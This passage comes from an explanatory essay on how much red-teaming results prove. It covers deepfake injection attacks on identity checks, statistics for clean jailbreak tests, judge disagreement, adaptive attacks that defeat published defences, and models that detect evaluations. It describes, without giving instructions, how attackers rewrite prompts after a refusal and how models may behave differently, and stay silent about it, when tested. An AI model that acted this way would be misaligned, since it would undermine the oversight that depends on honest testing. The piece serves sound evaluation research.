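Injection is also much easier to repeat. Suppose an attack works once in 300 tries. At the pace of iBeta's Level 1 tests, 300 tries with physical fakes would take about 16 hours of work. A program could send 300 videos much faster unless the service limited the number of attempts. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts from the European Association for Biometrics describe presentation attacks as mostly manual and injection attacks as far more scalable.

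### Generated faces and the new standards

Face-swapping software has made spoofing tools cheaper. In December 2025 MITRE published a case from the internal red team of iProov, a company that sells face verification. The team combined widely available face-swap tools with a virtual camera and got through the liveness checks of a mobile identity service in a test environment (Mitchell, 2025, *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*). KYC, or "know your customer", refers to the identity checks that banks carry out. PromptRiskDB's *Live Deepfake Image Injection to Evade Mobile KYC Verification* lists financial harm only as something the researchers could have caused, whereas the tax fraud caused actual harm.

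Generated faces particularly weaken active liveness detection. Asking a user to turn their head exposes a printed photograph, but a live face swap can pass this test by copying the attacker's movements onto the victim's face. SecurityBrief US quotes iProov's chief scientist describing an "explosion" of new ways to attack identity checks in 2025. iProov profits from fear of these attacks, so its description is weak evidence of how common they are. Its demonstration is better evidence that the attacks can work, though it doesn't show how many products are vulnerable.

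CEN, the European standards committee, published the first formal specification for testing against injection, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024 for a provisional period of three years. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the specification rates attacks by factors including the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge they require. iBeta began offering tests against it in June 2026. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), another sponsored article, iBeta's David Yambay says he believes Level 2 covers attacks with a total weight of up to 39 and Level 3 those up to 49. Virtual webcams belong to Level 2, while Level 3 includes tampering with the phone's operating system.

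Attacks get easier over time, which weakens fixed tests, and the weights help with this. Suppose an attack has a weight of 45, so only Level 3 covers it. If a new tool makes the attack simple enough to lose eight points, its weight falls to 37 and it becomes part of Level 2, without anyone rewriting the levels. iBeta's presentation levels have no such mechanism. A mask that costs $1,000 now and $200 in two years will meet the Level 2 budget by then, but a product that passed before the price fell keeps its letter. iBeta's public list still includes letters from 2021.

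An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, should follow in 2027. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists it as a working draft. ISO has also registered a project on how to test detectors of biometric deepfakes. The European and international documents both leave out the evaluation of cryptographic protections, although a camera that signs its pictures so that the software can recognize a substitute would be one of the most direct defences. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider such cameras technically possible but don't expect them to become mandatory soon.

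Early results under the European specification come mostly from vendors. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* advertises that the company's product blocked every attempt over 40 days of independent testing and refused 1.3% of real users. That refusal rate is far below iBeta's limit of 15%, which suggests that the product didn't block the attacks by refusing large numbers of real users. But readers can't calculate an upper limit on the attack success rate from the 40 days without knowing the number of attempts, and repeating one failed method hundreds of times reveals little about other methods.

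Face recognition still has a better testing system than most of the AI industry. Two buyers can read the same letter and see how many fakes the laboratory tried and roughly what each cost. Another laboratory could repeat much of the work. Few jailbreak results can be compared or repeated in this way, because the attacks are often secret and the testers' skill and access vary so much. The drawback of this consistency is that testers spend most of their time on attacks that are already on a list. The tax fraud began about six years before CEN published its specification, and throughout that time a product could pass every presentation test without anyone testing it for injection.

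iBeta does offer Biometric Update's *Non-standard biometric tech or project* as a description of one alternative, *ad hoc testing*, which can mix attacks from different levels and continue after a standard test would have stopped. The results are harder to compare, but a bank could ask for both: the standard test to choose between products, and a few weeks of open-ended attack on the one it plans to use, including the app, the phone and the connection between them.

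## What a test that finds nothing can prove

If every attack in a test fails, the result still gives an upper limit on how often such attacks succeed. The rule of three from the face recognition tests puts this limit at about 3/n after n independent attempts, with 95% confidence.

The public bounty before Fable 5's release produced no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts. The rule of three would give a much too reassuring upper limit on the success rate of 0.003%, or one success in about 33,000 attempts.

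The attempts weren't independent, because people who fail usually try something similar next. Suppose 500 people made 200 attempts each, and each person spent all 200 on variations of one idea that either works or doesn't. The bounty would then have tested 500 ideas, and the limit would be 0.6%. Real participants fall somewhere in between, and statisticians often approximate their contribution with an *effective sample size*,

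n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ measures how alike the results of one person's attempts are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the 100,000 attempts are worth about 4,800, and the limit is roughly 0.06%.

The limit also applies only to further attempts of the same kind. The bounty's participants couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation, so their failures don't limit how often somebody who can do both would succeed. Even a low success rate matters, because other people can copy a single successful attack. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a bounty of this size would find nothing 37% of the time, and the next 100,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

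### How far a clean result should change an opinion

A reader of a system card wants to know how much safer the model looks after the test than before it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, the model is unsafe and gives a harmful answer to a share u of the test prompts. Under the second, it is acceptably safe and does so for a smaller share s. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the *likelihood ratio* is

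Λ = [(1 − u) / (1 − s)]ⁿ.

The reader multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ. A value of Λ near 0 is strong evidence of safety, and a value of 1 is no evidence.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, which make the ratio 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at 44%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and for a test that finds a single harmful answer, always starting from 50%.

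| Unsafe rate and safe rate | Chance of "unsafe" after no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the first row, an unsafe model would have given about five harmful answers, so even a single harmful answer is evidence that the model is safe, and a clean result is strong evidence. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. In the last row, a clean result is almost no evidence of safety.

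To reduce the odds by a factor F, the test needs about

n ≈ ln F / (u − s)

prompts. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. If the safe rate is half the unsafe one, a test of that size can't even halve the odds once the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. That may sound negligible, but at one in 100,000, a service that received a million such requests a day would give ten harmful answers daily.

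The right value of F depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the evidence has to reduce the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 9,204 prompts at an unsafe rate of 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. Kaur doesn't claim that the rates of help with biological or chemical weapons fall below the feasible range, because nobody has good estimates of them. If they do, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other evidence.

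### Attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones

The same formula covers skilled attackers. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. After n independent campaigns that all fail,

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models (q₁) and 10% of safe ones (q₀), one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.11 and reduces the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A fixed benchmark with an unsafe rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to match that. But if q₀ is 85%, one failed campaign reduces the chance only to 40%, even though the attack beats unsafe models just as often. If q₀ is also 90%, a failure doesn't change the chance at all. An attack success rate measured on weak models gives only q₁, so it isn't enough to work out how much a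 failure should lower the chance that a model is unsafe.

Each campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last. For a second trial, a different person has to start again without the first person's notes. Counting each prompt as a trial would make the evidence look far stronger than it is, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for a developer to misuse the method.

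To estimate q₁, testers need a control, which is a model they already know is unsafe. Anthropic had something close to one for its automated attacker, which completed more than half of its tasks against two older models with weaker safeguards. The 20 hours that 10a Labs spent on ransomware are harder to interpret without a similar figure. Estimating q₀ would require a model that everyone agrees is safe, and no such model exists.

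### Do the assumptions hold?

Kaur's conclusion about 520 prompts doesn't depend much on using 0.05% as the safe rate. If the safe model never did any harm, the ratio would fall only from 0.77 to 0.59.

The independence of the prompts is more doubtful, because benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the effective size of a 520-prompt test is about 150, and the ratio rises to roughly 0.93. This makes Kaur's pessimistic results worse and narrows the range in which benchmarks are useful.

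The prompts also have to resemble what the model will face after release. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Kaur acknowledges that this is weak evidence against the benchmarks as tests of misuse, because their authors meant them to resemble attacks. A stronger check would compare them with a large public collection of real attacks, but Kaur knows of none.

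Many tests also record just one answer per prompt, although a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. With one answer per request and randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

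Those last two figures may be too high. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced harm even if none had. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of the result, unless the judge makes more mistakes on some models than others.

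Angell and colleagues also offer a way around Kaur's limit on feasible tests. They use *importance sampling*, which estimates the frequency of a rare event by making it common and then correcting for the change. First they alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer x then counts with the weight

P(x | original model) / P(x | altered model).

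Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. In 500 tries, the altered model gives about 50 harmful answers. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If testers instead sampled 500 answers directly from the original model, they would find no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

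Importance sampling matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Kaur's limit assumes that each trial is drawn from the original model, so it doesn't apply to importance sampling. Kaur had said that better scaling through adaptive methods would shift the limit. The smaller sample does shift it for a given prompt, but doesn't show that the number of samples needed stops growing in proportion to 1/p as harm gets rarer.

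The method also needs access to the model's internals, so only developers and well-connected testers can use it. It estimates how often a known prompt causes harm, but not whether somebody will find a worse one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) did consider varying inputs, but only for small models and formally specified sets of inputs, and nobody can specify such a set for the prompts that future attackers will invent.

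### What counts as a success

All of these formulas assume that the count of successes is correct. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published success rates don't support the comparisons people make with them. They say that the rates must describe comparable quantities and that the test must measure those quantities accurately.

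One study reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for gradient-guided search against the same Llama 2 model. The researchers generated one answer per request for gradient-guided search. For the new attack, they generated 392 answers per request under different settings and kept the one that looked most harmful. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better.

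Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests from another study, without any jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. On the same model, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes an elaborate jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

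Also, some of the requests labeled "harmful" were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

Judges can distort a comparison even when they are equally accurate on both models. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes caught) × a + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − a).

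If attacks on two models each succeed half the time, a judge that is 80% accurate on both can still produce different measured success rates. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the measured rate is 46%.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested how much the judge matters. They reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then gave the same answers from two older Llama models to eight automated judges from those papers. One researcher also labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand.

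The human labels put the attack's success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 the higher rate (4.4% against 1.9% for Llama-3), but OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama-3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%). The moderation tool had flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the HarmBench difference could be due to chance. A different human might also have labelled some answers differently.

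Disagreement between judges matters most for well-defended models, because when attacks rarely succeed, most of the successes may be ones that judges disagree about. The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and unanimously accepted ten. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human considered successful. When one attack was much stronger than the other, all eight judges agreed that it was better.

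A test that finds nothing also proves less if its judge misses successes. OpenAI's tool caught only 13 of the 48 successes. If a judge with that sensitivity flags nothing in n attempts, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 11/n instead of 3/n.

The measured rate can also depend on whether a test counts prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which found harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt. The rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24%, if only one answer to each of those four prompts was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were.

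### What the testers were told to look for

The instructions testers receive affect the result before anyone judges an answer. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran an experiment with instructions from five real exercises. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks against each of five open-weight models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

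Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

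The effects of examples and definitions are the least certain. The researchers didn't assign these features at random and had only five original sets of instructions, so something else about the instructions could explain the difference. Another limitation is that the attacker was an AI model following instructions written for people. But the broad pattern appeared again when the researchers used a stronger commercial model, both as attacker and target.

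Naming a specific harm sometimes made the attacks less successful. Of the attacks on GLM-5.2, one of the target models, 13.9% succeeded when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, but 5.3% did when they named the manufacture of a particular poison. A developer could therefore get a lower success rate by naming the harms its model guards against best. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least a description of them, with the results. They also point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody was told to look for.

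### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Testing a defence with a fixed set of attacks can give a precise success rate for those attacks but underestimate the success rate of an attacker who adapts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed this for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack to suit each defence and kept improving it. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. With the new attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

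The defences worked in four different ways:

- Some added instructions or markers to the prompt to keep the model on its task. Two of these let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones.
- Others trained the model on known attacks. One had reported a success rate of 2%, which rose to 96%.
- Filters looked for malicious text. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.
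- The last group relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Attackers beat one of these 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time once they did.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. Collectively, they solved every problem in a selected set, while automated search solved 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much was needed to break each defence. They tested each defence separately, and the automated attack on the filters could see the filter's confidence score. A commercial product combines several layers of defence, and its operator can ban accounts, so these rates don't predict how often an attack on Fable 5 or Astra would succeed. The rates are good evidence that a low success rate for old attacks is a poor guide to how often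 new ones will succeed.

AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, made about 50,000 attempts to jailbreak the Claude models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play, and at most 0.2% succeeded. In total, the institute confirmed jailbreaks that produced 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. Almost all of them came from an attacker model that rewrote its prompts after a refusal, usually only once or twice. A tester who used only the templates would have concluded that both models were almost impossible to jailbreak.

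Even an adaptive test can't prove robustness. Nasr and colleagues write that at most it can "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That failure is stronger evidence of robustness the harder the testers tried.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the underlying model showed significant awareness of being evaluated and didn't always mention it in its written reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal signals could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, and it thought test awareness was unlikely to have undermined its overall conclusions about Mythos 5.

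Even so, a modest amount of test awareness could make a clean result much less valuable. The campaign in the earlier example beats unsafe models 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. If an unsafe model recognizes the campaign as a test 80% of the time and then behaves like a safe model, the campaign's chance of success against it falls to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. One failed campaign then reduces the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 45%, instead of to 10%. More campaigns won't help much if the model recognizes the same setup every time.

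The problem of models recognising tests is greatest when the model's own conduct is under test, for example whether it would misuse its access to a company's files. It is probably smaller for jailbreaks that have to get past separate classifiers, which give the same text the same score whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic. They can also suppress the internal signals associated with test awareness and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.

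### Is red teaming security theatre?

In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found little structure or standardization in AI red teaming and asked whether it was "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Majumdar and colleagues raise similar concerns and complain that people treat red teaming as a cure-all when it is only a small part of what AI safety needs.

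The critics have a strong case against the way some companies use tests that find nothing. A developer usually chooses the testers, sets the rules and decides when the test ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had been unable to check the model's final safeguards, and Anthropic released Fable 5 while the institute's attack was still improving. Since unfinished testing didn't delay these releases, it is doubtful that any test result would have delayed them.

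Defenders of red teaming can point to the flaws it finds. CAISI's testers found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent's session, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. That finding was useful whether or not anyone could calculate a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing success rates, but they value red teaming as a way to discover problems nobody had thought of.

Defenders also argue that repeated testing makes attacks harder. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI, found that far fewer of its catalogued jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on earlier Claude models. It described a trend of models becoming harder to jailbreak but never fully secure. 0DIN makes money from such testing, and the drop may mostly show that Anthropic has blocked known jailbreaks. AI4I's results suggest this too, since fixed templates almost never worked but adaptive attacks still did. Tests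 with attackers who adapt give better evidence. UK AISI's experts have needed much longer to break some newer systems, although it has few timings and they are uncertain.

Making jailbreaks harder to find protects against people who lack the skill or patience to find their own. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

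It is therefore fair to call red teaming security theatre when a company advertises that testers found no universal jailbreak but doesn't reveal how hard they tried or whether their methods work on a weaker model. The criticism is much less fair when the testers' findings lead to repairs and somebody checks the repairs.

### Safety cases and audits

Red teaming can also be one piece of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's aim of noticing any jailbreak of Fable 5 before anyone used it at scale shows how one might look. The safety case would need evidence for at least these claims:

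1. Skilled attackers need a certain number of days to find a serious jailbreak.
2. Anthropic's monitoring notices such attackers, or the first misuse, sooner than the jailbreak could spread.
3. Anthropic can then block the method or the accounts quickly.

The eight rounds of testing before launch addressed only the first claim. Writing out the argument would have made it obvious that evidence for the second claim was missing.

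Kaur suggests calculating the most that each source of evidence could change the odds. A safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence were higher than all its sources together could support. Kaur isn't sure that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative judgments, and hasn't worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence. A more immediate proposal is a standard form for reporting clean results, which would include the number of independent trials, what counts as one trial, the number of harmful answers, and the attack's success rate on a control model. Developers would also commit to their criteria before testing. Most of this would take little extra work because the developers already have the data.

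Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with secure access to staff and to confidential information, including model internals and company records. The auditors would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm inside it before any public release. Their conclusions would expire when the system changed significantly. Under such a rule, a finding about Fable 5's safeguards at launch would have lapsed three weeks later, when Anthropic added a classifier.

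Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier developers. The second relies less on the developer's own statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. The third and fourth are not feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer.

Deep access would solve some of the problems in the earlier cases. An auditor could check whether the version under test had the same configuration as the released product, which would have exposed the fault in UK AISI's retest of GPT-5.5. With access to the model's internals, an auditor could also use importance sampling to estimate the rates of rare harmful answers. But auditors would also need to be independent, and a company that pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend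 standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways of paying for audits. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for auditors of public companies.
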